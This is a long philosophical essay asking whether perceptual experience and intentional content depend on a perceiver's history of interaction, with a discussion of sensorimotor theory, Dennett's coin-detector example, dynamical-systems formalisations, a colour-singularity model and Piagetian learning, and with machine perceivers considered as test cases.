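# Does perceptual experience depend on a history of interaction with the world, and can artificial perceivers have genuine intentional content?

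## What would it mean for experience to depend on a perceiver's past?

A person who holds a bottle with closed eyes feels a whole bottle, although the skin touches the glass at only a few places. If the hand keeps still, even those places soon send little to the brain, because the receptors in the skin adapt. Theories of perception differ over what makes up for the missing input. According to enactive and sensorimotor theories, it is mainly the skills that a perceiver forms by moving about and handling things, so these theories give the perceiver's past an unusually large role. Theorists disagree about whether past handling is merely the usual way people come to feel whole bottles or part of what makes an experience the experience of a whole bottle. The dispute also bears on machines that classify pictures, describe them or steer by them, since training gives each of these machines a past.

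The bottle example comes from the brain scientist Donald MacKay, and two later versions of it show how the dispute arises. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) explain the feeling of holding a bottle by the holder's present state. The holder's brain is "tuned" to what would happen if the hand moved, such as the grip narrowing towards the neck or smooth glass giving way to a rough paper label further down. In *Enactive Vision*, Myin and Degenaar explain the same feeling by the holder's past experience of touching and exploring bottles. Both papers use the term attunement for a sensitivity in perception and action to how stimulation changes with movement, but Myin and Degenaar's definition also requires that the organism acquired this sensitivity through a history of interactions. The difference doesn't matter for ordinary people, whose tuning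 did come from practice, but it would matter for someone who had the tuning without ever having touched a bottle.

### Experience, content and aboutness

A perceptual experience is a conscious episode of seeing, hearing, touching and so on. Its phenomenal character is what it is like to have it, such as how hard the glass feels. *The Contents of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "experience" only for episodes that have phenomenal character. A camera that fires its shutter when a face comes into view responds to faces, but whether it experiences anything is a separate question.

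Intentional content is what a state represents as being so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the contents of a newspaper rather than those of a bucket. A newspaper's contents in this sense are what its stories report, which can be wrong. On the most common account, the content of an experience is the set of conditions under which it would be accurate. Someone who looks into a mirror without knowing it may seem to see a red fish in front of her when the fish is behind her. Her experience is inaccurate because it represents a fish where there is none. Likewise, the feeling of a whole bottle is inaccurate if the far side of the bottle has broken off.

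Some philosophers deny that experiences have content. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, held that the sensory part of an experience is a raw feel and that only the judgement accompanying it can be right or wrong. Charles Travis, a present-day philosopher, holds that seeing presents us with a piece of our surroundings, which we then take one way or another. If an onlooker sees two dinner guests touch hands and wrongly takes them for lovers, the mistake is in how she takes what she sees. If either philosopher is right, experiences have no content for a perceiver's past to shape, though her past could still shape her judgements.

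Intentionality is the broader property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) observe in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Unlike ordinary relations, such as sitting on a chair, intentionality can involve something that doesn't exist, as when children believe in Santa Claus. Philosophers distinguish between derived and original intentionality. The sentences in a book have derived intentionality, because they are about things only through the interpretation of writers and readers. The states of mind of those writers and readers supposedly have original intentionality, which means they are about things in their own right. Tim Crane, in *Intentionality* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarks that if we could establish that a computer had original intentionality, it would be natural to describe it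 as having a mind.

Dennett gives an example in which the meaning of a machine's state depends on the machine's past. A vending machine built in the United States enters a certain state whenever it accepts a quarter. It would work equally well in Panama, which for some years had a coin, the quarter-balboa, that American mints struck from the same stock as the quarter and that matched it in weight, thickness, diameter and metal. Suppose two such machines stand side by side in Panama, alike in every part and different only in how they got there: a Panamanian firm ordered one to accept quarter-balboas, and the other arrived by mistake. Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, holds that the first machine's state means that a quarter-balboa is present. He holds that the second machine's state means nothing when it first accepts a coin, and continues to mean nothing until somebody puts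 the machine to use.

Few people object to this verdict about a vending machine, whose intentionality is derived anyway. More contentiously, Dennett extends it to people, denying that anyone has original intentionality. In his view, a shopping list held in memory has exactly the same standing as a list on paper. He names Jerry Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske among his opponents, who hold that there is a fact about what a person's state means regardless of how anyone interprets it. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to another of Dennett's papers, argues that he has not shown that thoughts lack content of their own. This dispute leaves open the possibility that a state has its content in its own right and still owes that content to a past, provided that past was not a matter of someone interpreting or using the state.

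### Cause or part

Nobody disputes that perception depends on action in some ways. Turning around brings different things into view, and sniffing one's way across a room helps to find the source of a smell. Susan Hurley gave the name "Input-Output Picture" to the view that action affects perception only by changing the input to the senses, and that perception depends directly on that input alone. *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes theories that reject this picture and claim that perception can also depend on action constitutively. A cause of something brings it about, as an oven does a loaf of bread. What constitutes something is all or part of what it is, as flour is part of the loaf.

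A past event can be part of what makes a present thing the kind of thing it is, even though it is not an ingredient of that thing. Burnt skin is sunburn only if the sun burned it, so a burn from a lamp would not be sunburn even if it matched cell for cell. The claim that the past is constitutive of experience has this form. The comparison also shows why people resist the claim, since the two burns hurt alike and may seem to differ only in their label. Given what Dennett and Millikan hold about coin detectors, it is not so strange to suppose that a perceiver's past settles what an experience represents. It is much stranger to suppose that the past settles how an experience feels, because two people could then be alike in every present respect and yet feel different things.

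The claim that experience depends constitutively on skill is easily mistaken for the claim that it depends constitutively on the past. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the main thesis of Alva Noë's book *Action in Perception* is that perceptual awareness depends constitutively on sensorimotor knowledge, which is roughly a practical grasp of how sensation changes with movement. A perceiver has that knowledge now, so experience could consist partly in exercising it even if years of practice were only its cause.

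One might object that this treats constitution as holding at an instant. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020), in *Attuning to the World*, note that arguments for locating consciousness in the brain have typically done the same, and they propose that constitution can take place over time. Their example is the feeling of being at home in a familiar culture, which is missing in culture shock. They argue that cycles of engagement with the world, constrained by cultural practices, constitute this feeling. This seems reasonable for a process still under way, much as a melody includes notes that have already sounded. It is less clear that it applies to a process that ended long ago. A woman who last handled a bottle twenty years ago is not in the middle of a cycle of bottle-handling, so a theorist who claims that those episodes help constitute what she feels today needs a further argument.

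### What the past might settle, and whose past it is

The claim that experience depends on a perceiver's past could mean that without a suitable past there would be no experience at all. It could also mean that the past determines what an experience is like, so that a different upbringing would have made glass feel different, or that the past determines what the experience is about. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The philosopher David Papineau, whose view *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* examines, takes sensory experiences to be intrinsic to the subject and only contingently correlated with conditions in the world. If he is right, a theorist could hold that history connects an experience with bottles while denying that history affects how it feels. An argument that establishes a historical account of content therefore does not by itself establish a historical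 account of consciousness.

Perceptual experience might depend on the past of the individual or of the species. In 1842 Samuel Bailey objected to the doctrine that touch must teach sight about distance, pointing out that some newborn animals respond appropriately to things around them almost as soon as their eyes open. This is a problem for the view that each individual has to learn to see. It is much less of a problem for the view that the species' past is enough, since natural selection may have built into newborns the abilities that their ancestors' interactions with the world favoured. The enactivist tradition counts evolution as part of the relevant history alongside the individual's life, so evidence of inborn abilities cannot refute it outright. But the thesis becomes weaker and harder to test the further back the relevant past may lie.

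On the historical view, a certain past is part of what makes a state the experience it is, or part of what gives it its content. On the present-state view, a subject's past matters only through its effects on the subject's present condition. Some versions of this second view also include the subject's present surroundings, so a person who moves to a place where different things look like horses may eventually come to see those things rather than horses.

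The two views have different implications for duplicates. Suppose two people are alike down to the last cell and are in the same surroundings, but came to be that way by different routes. The present-state view implies that their experiences have the same character and content. The historical view allows their experiences to differ. In the extreme case of Swampman, a duplicate formed by chance with no past, it may imply that the duplicate perceives nothing. Real people with different pasts are never exact duplicates. Someone who grew up in the dark, or who has never used her hands, differs from other people in her present brain and body as well as in her past, so both views can explain what she can or cannot perceive. Studies of development may therefore show how much the past matters as a cause of experience, but they cannot by themselves show that experience depends on the past in any other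 way.

### From Berkeley to enactivism

The idea that what perceivers experience depends on what they have done is old. George Berkeley argued in his *New Theory of Vision* (1709) that sight by itself delivers only light and colour. On his account, a tree looks distant because its visible appearance has come to suggest what the perceiver would touch after walking a certain distance. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz described perceptions as signs that we have learned to use in controlling our movements. He extended the role of movement to the flat layout of the visual field, where each place is associated with an impulse to turn the eyes towards it. Both accounts fit the present-state view, because an association or a sign, once learned, works as a present condition of the perceiver. The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty moved the emphasis from learned associations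 to the living body and its practical habits. According to *Enactivism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enactivism took its idea of a "lived body" mainly from him.

Enactivism dates from *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. They opposed the view that cognition consists in representing a world that is already there. They held that cognition instead brings forth both a world and a mind "on the basis of a history of the variety of ..." the creature performs (quoted by Myin and Degenaar). This makes history central but leaves the kind of dependence unclear, since "on the basis of" could describe either a cause or a constituent.

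Myin and Degenaar's own account leaves open whether a perceiver's past matters beyond the traces it leaves. They deny that the past must be represented to have effects now. A bird's wings suit the air without representing it, and a perceiver's attunement may likewise suit the world without describing it. They hold that past interactions change the organism, and that these changes keep their causal powers and so connect the past to the present. A defender of the present-state view could accept all of this, including that the traces need not be representations, and still hold that nothing beyond the traces matters.

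### Three machines

O'Regan and Noë considered machines from the start, describing a missile guidance system that is "tuned to" the way its target's image shifts and shrinks as the missile turns and slows. In their view, this tuning is not enough for visual awareness; a creature, "or a machine for that matter", must also use its mastery in thought and planning. The example does not require the missile to have learned from earlier flights, since engineers could have written the program.

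Many current artificial perceivers do learn, in that training sets their weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. Imagine three of them with a bottle in view. The first, an image classifier, was trained on still photographs labelled by people, and it outputs the word "bottle". The second was trained on text and images together. It can answer questions about the bottle, and its answers may include the claim that the label probably continues round the back, which it could have picked up from what people have written. Neither model has ever moved a camera to check what is behind an object. The third is a robot that learned by reaching, gripping and dropping, so its training included the changes that its own movements caused in its camera image.

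The robot's past looks most like the one that Myin and Degenaar describe, and the classifier's looks least like it. But Dennett's question about the coin detector applies to all three machines, since people chose the labels, wrote the text and set the robot's tasks. Unlike human perceivers, the machines can also be copied. If an engineer copies the robot's weights into a new body of the same make, the new robot will reach for the bottle much as the old one does, without any practice.

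## How does the sensorimotor theory explain what an experience is like?

A robot that receives another robot's weights also receives its sensitivity to how the camera image changes with movement. O'Regan and Noë hold that such sensitivities largely account for what an experience is like. They developed this theory because they were dissatisfied with explanations that appeal only to the brain. Some neuroscientists, for example, have linked consciousness to groups of brain cells that fire in step 40 to 70 times a second. O'Regan and Noë object that even a perfect match between these rhythms and conscious experience would not explain why the rhythms should feel like anything. They raise a similar objection to a doctrine dating back to Müller in 1838, that seeing differs from hearing because signals from the eye travel along particular nerves to a particular part of the brain. In their view,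 the doctrine does not explain why signals that arrive there should be visual.

Their alternative starts from an analogy. Engineers are steering an underwater vessel when a sea monster mixes up the cables, so that the lights and dials in the control room stop making sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can still work out which lights belong to which sensors. They argue that the brain is in the same position, because nothing about a nerve signal by itself marks it as coming from the eye or the ear. Signals from the two differ in how they change when the perceiver moves.

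### Sensorimotor contingencies and their mastery

A sensorimotor contingency is a regular way in which sensory stimulation changes with movement. Some contingencies depend on the sense organ. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts. It expands when the viewer walks forward and disappears during a blink. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between its arrival at one ear and the other, and walking towards the source makes it louder while hardly affecting its pitch. According to O'Regan and Noë, these differences make seeing and hearing different kinds of experience. They point out that nobody looks for an inner essence of horse-riding to explain why it feels different from riding a motorcycle.

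Other contingencies depend on the object. A round coin projects an ellipse when it tilts and a larger image when it comes closer. O'Regan and Noë propose that the visual quality of a shape just is the set of distortions the shape would undergo if it or the viewer moved. Their best example is a straight line. If the eye moves along a very long line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, but if the eye moves off the line, the stimulation changes. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled, so a perceiver could detect straightness without a straight row of active cells anywhere in the brain. Here the theory does better than an appeal to a neural code, because it explains why this pattern of stimulation should go with straightness rather than something else.

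The sensorimotor theory explains softness similarly. The philosopher Erik Myin uses the example of squeezing a sponge. According to the theory, the softness lies in how the sponge yields as the fingers close. It cannot be the pressure on the skin at a given moment, because a firm grip on a sponge and a light grip on a brick might press equally hard.

Perceivers must also master these regularities. This mastery is practical. Most people couldn't describe how a curved surface changes in appearance as they walk past it, but they notice when the usual regularities fail, for example when new glasses make the world seem to swim as they turn their heads. Perceivers must also be using their mastery at the time. A person who has learned the regularities of thousands of objects uses only some of that knowledge at any moment, and the part she is using determines what she perceives.

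That is still not enough for awareness, as with the guided missile. A driver who is deep in conversation adjusts to the red car ahead without noticing that it is red. She becomes visually aware of the colour if, for example, she remarks on it to her passenger. O'Regan and Noë treat awareness as a matter of degree, since even an inattentive driver may take in that a traffic light will make her late.

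### Whole scenes and hidden sides

The retina registers fine detail and colour well only near its centre, yet a whole room looks detailed and coloured. O'Regan and Noë argue that the brain does not need to combine successive glimpses into an internal picture, as a common explanation holds, because the room itself is an "outside memory" that the viewer can consult by moving her eyes or her attention. Whenever she checks whether she can see some part of the room, checking makes her see it. They borrow a comparison with a refrigerator light, which seems always to be on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door.

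Easy access cannot be the whole explanation, since we also have easy access to many of our memories. O'Regan and Noë add that sudden changes in the visual field automatically attract attention, so viewers feel that nothing can happen in front of them unnoticed. Forgetting does not attract attention in this way, so a person can forget a Latin noun overnight without noticing.

If this is right, we should miss large changes when something masks their suddenness. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *What it is like to see*, call this effect, known as change blindness, a striking prediction of their approach. In a typical experiment, a photograph alternates with an altered copy of itself, with a brief blank screen in between. Viewers may search for many seconds before they notice that, say, an aeroplane has lost an engine. This is evidence against the idea that we hold a complete picture of the scene and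 compare each new glimpse with it. But it doesn't show that the brain stores no detailed picture. Viewers might store the first photograph in detail and lose it when the second appears, or keep both and fail to compare them. Noë later became more cautious. The 2001 theory denied that the brain re-presents the world, whereas Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, considers it very likely that there are representations in the brain and denies only that perceiving consists in building a representation.

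In the book that the précis summarises, Noë applies the same idea to the hidden sides of objects. Someone looking at a tomato sees only the part that faces her, but it looks to her like a whole tomato with a back. Noë thinks the back is present to her as something accessible, because she has a practical grasp of how moving around the tomato would bring it into view. He thinks this is more than a belief about the tomato, and that it doesn't require her to picture the back. His account makes seeing resemble touch, which he takes as his model for all perception. A blind person who taps her way around a cluttered room perceives the room although her cane touches only one spot at a time.

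One difficulty is that a tomato in a closed box is also within reach, since the viewer could open the lid, but it doesn't seem visually present. O'Regan and Noë reply that blinking and eye movements don't change the stimulation she gets from a thing in a box. But they don't change the stimulation she gets from the back of a tomato on the table either. O'Regan and Noë also say that moving the head makes parts of a half-hidden object appear and disappear much as blinking does, so we see the object, or "almost" see it. This seems about right for the tomato on the table, whose back is less vividly present than its front. But presence then depends on how closely one kind of access resembles another, and the theory would need a way to measure that resemblance before it could predict how present a hidden thing should seem.

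### A formal version

Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, point out that the theory's central term had never received an exact definition, and that writers had used it for several different things. They describe a perceiver and its surroundings as a set of quantities that continuously change one another. In outline, with a dot for rate of change:

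- ė = E(e, p): the environment e changes by itself and with the position and posture p of the body.
- ṡ = S(e, a): the sensor readings s change with the environment and with the perceiver's internal state a, such as the activity of its neurons.
- ȧ = A(a, s): the internal state changes with its own activity and with the sensor readings.
- ṁ = M(a): the motor commands m change with the internal state.
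- ṗ = B(m): the motor commands move the body, which alters what reaches the sensors.

Buhrmann and colleagues then distinguish four kinds of regularity. The *sensorimotor environment* is how the sensor readings would change with any movement, including movements the perceiver would never make. To find it, one removes the equation for ṁ, varies m freely and records what happens to s. Most of O'Regan and Noë's examples are of this kind, including the straight line on the retina. Buhrmann and colleagues compare this environment to the walls of a room, which limit what a person can do there but don't determine whether she meditates or exercises. The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths that the perceiver can follow once its own responses determine its movements. A *sensorimotor coordination* is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps with some task. A *sensorimotor strategy* is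 a way of organising coordinations that the perceiver regularly uses because it has proved better by some standard, such as speed or effort.

With a sponge, the sensorimotor environment includes the rise in pressure as the fingers close. Suppose a person tends to squeeze until she meets a certain resistance and then lets go. The resulting rhythm belongs to her habitat. It becomes a coordination if she uses it to tell soft sponges from hard ones, since her fingers travel further into a soft sponge before they meet that resistance. If she has to sort thousands of sponges, she may learn the strategy of giving each one a single quick squeeze.

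Buhrmann and colleagues tested the first three definitions on a simulated agent that moves left and right along a circular track. Its task is to stay near narrow bell-shaped bumps and leave wide ones. It has one distance sensor, and its network of one internal neuron and one motor neuron receives only the rate at which the sensor's reading changes. The bumps vary in height and position, so no single reading is enough to identify them. The agent is rather like a blind person recognising shapes with the tip of a cane. The researchers used artificial evolution, repeatedly varying the network's settings and keeping those that did best, rather than programming the solution.

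The agent's sensorimotor environment is simple enough to write down. If h(p) is the height of a bump at distance p from its peak, and the agent moves with velocity v, the signal it receives is

s = h′(p) · v,

the slope of the bump at that point multiplied by the velocity. The bump is symmetrical, so the slope at −p is the opposite of the slope at p, and s stays the same if both p and v change sign. From this symmetry Buhrmann and colleagues predicted that an agent with its motor signal reversed would still solve the task but would explore the opposite side of the bump, and it did. Yet the formula doesn't explain why the agent stays near narrow bumps, because it holds for any agent with this body, including one that ignores the bumps.

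That requires the habitat. Under a constant signal, the network drives the agent towards one of two steady velocities, about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other. Neither is zero, so the agent can stay near a peak only by moving back and forth. It approaches narrow and wide bumps in the same way. At a narrow bump, the approach carries it far enough for the signal to start switching it between the two velocities, and it oscillates close to the peak. At a wide bump, one velocity prevails and the agent moves away. Both patterns are coordinations because both reliably serve the task, which was too simple to require a strategy. The oscillation depends on the bump as much as on the network, because each movement changes the signal and so shifts the network's steady state before the network can reach it.

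Buhrmann and colleagues conclude that an agent can master contingencies without representing them. The network contains no description of bumps or of how signals change with movement, only tendencies to move one way or the other. The simulation makes the notion of mastery more precise, but it also shows that mastery may require no more than two artificial neurons on a track, a system that hardly anyone would suppose has experiences.

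### Why some colours stand out

Colour seems harder for the theory to explain than softness, since people can see that a surface is red without squeezing it or walking around it. Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, tried to explain why people see red and blue, but not yellowish green, as elementary colours. They examined how the light from a surface changes when the illumination changes.

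The human eye has three types of colour receptor, or cone, so it registers any light as three numbers. Let u stand for the three numbers that a light would produce if it shone directly into the eye, and v for the three it produces after reflection from a surface. Philipona and O'Regan found that for each surface a single 3 × 3 matrix A gives, to a very close approximation,

v = A u

for a wide range of lights. The error was at most about 1.5% of the total variance. This is not obvious in advance, because a surface reflects a different fraction of the light at every wavelength and the three cone signals leave out most of that detail. The equation would hold exactly if every light were a mixture of three basic spectra, and natural daylight comes close to that.

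The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks its input along certain directions. A neutral grey surface shrinks everything by the same factor, so its three eigenvalues are equal. If one eigenvalue is zero, the matrix is singular, and the reflected signals lie in a plane however the illumination varies. If two are zero, the signals lie along a line. Real surfaces only come close to these cases, so Philipona and O'Regan measured how close. They arranged the eigenvalues in order of size, r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₃, and took the larger of the ratios r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₃. In three invented examples, a grey surface with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1; a surface with 0.6, 0.05 and 0.04 scores 12, because its signals lie almost along a line; and one with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.05 scores 14, because its signals lie almost in a plane. Among real colour samples, certain reds, greens and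 blues were nearly linear and certain yellows nearly planar.

People's actions constantly change the light on things, as when they tilt a book or carry an apple out of the shade. When this happens, the signal from a nearly singular surface varies in fewer ways, so it is more predictable. *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities* (Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan, 2015) suggests that the colours of such surfaces could therefore serve as reference points for recognising colours under changing light.

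The researchers tested the model against the World Color Survey, in which speakers from 110 non-industrialised societies picked the best examples of their languages' basic colour terms from a set of standard chips. The most popular choices match the best examples of English red, yellow, green and blue. Across 320 coloured chips, Witzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between how singular a chip is and how often people chose it, so singularity accounts for 41% of the variation in their choices. Saturation could explain part of this correlation, since more singular chips tend to be more saturated and people often choose saturated chips. With saturation held constant, the correlation fell to 0.54. That is substantial for a model that uses no information about language or culture, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

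Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, objected that the empirical significance of the original study's mathematics was unclear, that its singularity index was faulty and that its comparison with the naming data lacked necessary quantitative analysis. Philipona and O'Regan responded in *Reply to Johnson and Wright* that their critics had misunderstood the paper's purpose, its results and some elementary mathematics. The correlations that Witzel and colleagues later calculated partly answer the complaint about quantification, but they don't resolve the dispute about the index because they rely on essentially the same one.

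Witzel and colleagues also tested where the pattern comes from by replacing the human cones in their calculations with very different imaginary sensors, and daylight with fluorescent, random and single-wavelength lights. The pattern largely survived, provided that the sensors and the lights covered the whole visible spectrum. It depended mainly on how the surfaces reflect light. A perceiver's past therefore does not create the pattern, though it could explain how the perceiver becomes sensitive to it. The correlation doesn't show that past experience has this effect, since it relates properties of paint to choices of words, and none of the data concern anyone's experience of handling surfaces. Natural selection could have built the sensitivity in, or the sensitivity might play no part in people's choices.

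### Does this explain what red is like?

Even if the colour model is correct, the index by itself can't explain what red is like, because some reds and some greens both score highly and look nothing alike. It could at most explain why both stand out. It also doesn't cover all the elementary colours. Black, white and grey are elementary too, but neutral surfaces get the lowest possible score. Witzel and colleagues account for them separately because, they say, a single number, lightness, describes what such a surface does to light. The full matrix does distinguish red from green, but a computer can calculate the matrix of a tomato's skin from a table of measurements, and presumably nothing looks red to the computer.

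O'Regan and Noë would say that the computer doesn't meet their conditions, because it isn't exploring anything or using its mastery to think and plan. They suggest that once a perceiver meets those conditions, very little is left to explain. In their view, experience is a way of exploring the world, so it is a mistake to look for something that generates it.

The reply is coherent, but it weakens O'Regan and Noë's original objection to brain-based theories. They asked why rhythms in the brain should feel like anything, but the same question applies to exploring the world with mastery and using that mastery in planning. If they can answer that the experience simply is the exploring, a neuroscientist can equally identify it with the rhythm. Their theory does better at explaining comparisons, such as why soft things feel different from hard ones and why seeing differs from hearing, which a rhythm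 of 40 cycles a second does not explain. These explanations cover how experiences differ for a creature that has them, but not why there is experience at all, and someone who thinks that the brain alone produces experience could accept many of them. O'Regan and Noë describe their proposal as a general framework that experiments cannot directly verify, so support for it has to come from more specific models, such as the one for colour.

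### A present ability or the product of a past?

The theory also leaves unclear whether mastery has to be learned. O'Regan and Noë require perceivers to be currently exercising their mastery, and they credit a guided missile with mastery of airplane tracking. In both cases they seem to mean an ability that something could have regardless of how it got it. But elsewhere they write that the brain has "extracted" the laws of perception and that perceivers draw on memorised "action recipes", which suggests that mastery is the result of learning.

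In describing the Input-Output Picture, which he opposes, Noë remarks that the force of a boxer's punch doesn't depend on how the boxer learned to throw it. One could argue that, likewise, the role of sensorimotor knowledge in his own view doesn't depend on how the perceiver acquired it.

The formal version helps to locate the ambiguity. Suppose someone typed random numbers into a network and by luck reproduced the settings of the evolved agent on the track. In the same body and surroundings, the lucky agent would have the same sensorimotor environment and habitat as the evolved one, because the present values in the equations fix both. It could not have a strategy, because Buhrmann and colleagues define strategies as developed, acquired or selected because they met some standard. Whether it would have coordinations depends on what makes a movement pattern serve a goal. Buhrmann and colleagues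 leave this open, but mention accounts based on self-correcting mechanisms, a species' evolutionary past, and an agent's own activity of making sense of its surroundings. If only a past can give a pattern its goal, the lucky agent has no coordinations, even though it moves exactly as the evolved agent does.

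## Must perceptual skill be acquired, or only possessed?

The lucky agent moves along its track just as the evolved one does, but whether it has mastered anything depends on what mastery is. Sensorimotor theorists have understood mastery as knowledge of how stimulation changes with movement, a bodily ability to use those changes, or a sensitivity acquired by interacting with the world. Only the last of these requires past interaction by definition.

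### Knowledge, ability or acquired sensitivity

O'Regan and Noë's wording favours knowledge, since they describe vision as exploration "mediated by knowledge" of sensorimotor contingencies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noë holds that people perceive only when they understand the stimulation they receive. He gives the example of words on a wall, which do not show up for someone who can't read.

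The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed this reading using predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its model of the world when the predictions fail. In Seth's version, the model also covers movements the perceiver doesn't make, such as how the image of a tomato would change if she walked around it. Brains presumably learn most of these predictions, but her experience depends on the model she has now. Predictions sound like representations, which many enactivists reject, so *Radical Sensorimotor Enactivism & Predictive Processing* outlines a non-representational form of predictive processing and uses it to explain what the brain contributes to sensorimotor knowledge.

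The ability reading is clearest in Pak (2025). In *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, attunement depends on how an agent can use sensorimotor constraints in its habits. A constraint is a physical law that links movement to sensation. A habit is an action, extended over time, that produces a particular sensory state. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it keeps rising in her visual field at a steady speed and growing at a steady rate. If the ball drifts to the left, she moves left, and its image shifts back to the right. She is attuned to this constraint if her body can use it to make the catch.

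Pak also describes experiments in which Mandyam Srinivasan and his colleagues flew bees down a corridor with vertical markers on its walls. Changing the spacing of the markers could make the bees fly closer to one side. The bees might have been responding to how fast edges expanded in their view or to the amount of contrast reaching each eye. When the researchers controlled for contrast, spacing still affected the bees' path, so they concluded that the bees were responding to the edges. They could establish this without finding out whether the bees had learned to do it.

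Myin and Degenaar, by contrast, include acquisition in their definition of attunement. Attunement has an external aspect, the conditions to which the organism is attuned, and an internal aspect, the changes in the organism that make this possible. These changes, which they compare to a bird's wings, need not represent anything. With colour, someone who has seen surfaces under many kinds of light becomes sensitive to how each surface reflects light, and can then recognise a surface from very few cues, as one recognises a friend from a glimpse. They explain experience in dreams and paralysis similarly.

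In the colour example, the surface looks as it does because the perceiver has the sensitivity, and her history explains how she came to have it. Someone who had the sensitivity without the history would not count as attuned in Myin and Degenaar's sense. But this follows from how they use "attuned" and does not show that the surface would look any different to her.

### Hutto's case against mediating knowledge

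Myin and Degenaar prefer attunement over knowledge partly because of an argument by Daniel Hutto. In *Knowing what?* (2005), Hutto starts from Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is the case, such as that the Romans had a camp in a certain place, and knowing how to do something, such as tie a reef knot. Ryle argued that knowing how cannot consist in knowing rules. If a person had to consult a rule to act intelligently, she would need another rule for when and how to apply the first, and so on without end.

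O'Regan and Noë say that sensorimotor knowledge is practical, but Hutto points out that they often describe it as knowledge of facts. They write that the brain assumes, judges and concludes things. They also say that to have the feeling of seeing a stationary object is to know that its image would shift one way on the retina if the eyes moved left, and the other way if they moved right. Hutto rewrites this as a claim about knowing how to move the eyes to make the image shift, which is implausible because hardly anyone knows how to do anything with their retina.

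As Myin and Degenaar summarise the argument, knowledge cannot both be implicit and mediate perception. If it mediates, it seems to be a stage between stimulation and experience at which the perceiver, or her brain, represents what would happen if she moved, which is the kind of explanation sensorimotor theorists wanted to avoid. If it is purely practical, it is evident in how the perceiver explores and is not a separate stage that makes exploring possible.

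This is a good argument against stored rules, but not against every kind of mediation. The agent on the track has two neurons between its sensor and its motor, and their settings explain why it stays near narrow bumps, although the network contains no description of a bump. A defender of practical knowledge could say that human mastery is a much more complicated case of the same thing. Hutto would probably ask what the word "knowledge" adds. He observes that a falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without having mastered it, and sees no reason to describe our sensory systems differently just because they are complex and inside the skull. But a rock never gets better at falling, whereas people who put on goggles that invert the image can get better at seeing where things are. A notion of skill could explain this improvement, whether or not we call the skill knowledge.

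Hutto also doubts that seeing is a learned skill. He thinks it is more like breathing than dancing, at least in its basic forms. It develops over time, but nobody trains for it, and people can't show each other how to see as they can show how to tie a shoelace. If he is right, basic seeing involves no skill, so the question of whether perceptual skill must be acquired hardly arises for it. But people can learn an ability without being able to demonstrate it. Adults must have learned to recognise a friend's voice, for example, though they can't show anyone how they do it.

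Hutto also objects that if experience consisted in having the right expectations, a person whose expectations failed should stop having an experience, but in fact she is merely surprised. Sensorimotor theorists could respond that poorer mastery gives a poorer or different experience. Hutto replies that mastery can fall short in countless ways, so it would have no special connection to experience. This doesn't follow, because fluency in French consists in mastery of French even though people speak it with countless degrees of fluency.

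### How perceivers learn

Sensorimotor theorists need mastery to come in degrees, because otherwise they can't explain how anyone learns to perceive something new. If a person can perceive only what she has already mastered, it is unclear what she could practise on. In *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014) compare this to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is. They propose that learners gradually adjust skills they already have. They take the details from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who called this process equilibration.

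Piaget called a repeating pattern of action a scheme. His best-known example is a baby feeding at the breast, who sucks, swallows the milk, breathes, and then sucks again. The baby *assimilates* something that fits an existing scheme and *accommodates* something that requires the scheme to change. A bottle differs from a breast in shape and texture, so the baby has to change the timing and strength of its sucking. Assimilation and accommodation continually make schemes more stable against such disturbances, a process called equilibration.

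Di Paolo and colleagues restate this in the terms that Buhrmann and colleagues introduced. They write a scheme as a cycle,

A × A′ → B × B′ → C × C′ → A × A′,

where A, B and C are classes of sensorimotor coordinations, such as sucking, swallowing and breathing, and A′, B′ and C′ are the conditions in the environment that go with them, such as the breast, the milk and the air. A scheme assimilates the conditions A′ if it meets two requirements:

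- *Stability*: what the agent does and what happens around it keep each other within A and A′.
- *Transition*: together they lead on to B and B′.

A scheme can break down in two ways. Suppose a girl has learned to bounce a ball on a level floor. If she tries a much heavier ball, her usual push no longer works. This is a failure of stability, which Piaget called an *obstacle*. If she tries her usual ball on a slope, she may push it in the right way, but it doesn't return to the same place. This is a failure of transition, called a *lacuna* because it reveals a gap in what she can cope with. In both cases, the relation between her and her surroundings breaks down, and the cause could lie in either.

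To repair the scheme, something in the girl has to change, for instance the connections between some of her neurons. (She could also change her surroundings by finding a flatter piece of floor.) Suppose that on the slope she ends up in a state e, with the ball out of reach, instead of a state in B. After some change in her nervous system, she tries a new movement b₁, such as stepping downhill as the ball rises. This movement doesn't belong to B either, but it leads on to C, so the cycle continues. She has now accommodated the slope, and the class B has grown to

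B₁ = B ∪ {b₁}.

If the change spoils her bouncing on level ground, she will have to relearn that too. A scheme can also split in two, as when a baby develops separate ways of feeding from the breast and the bottle.

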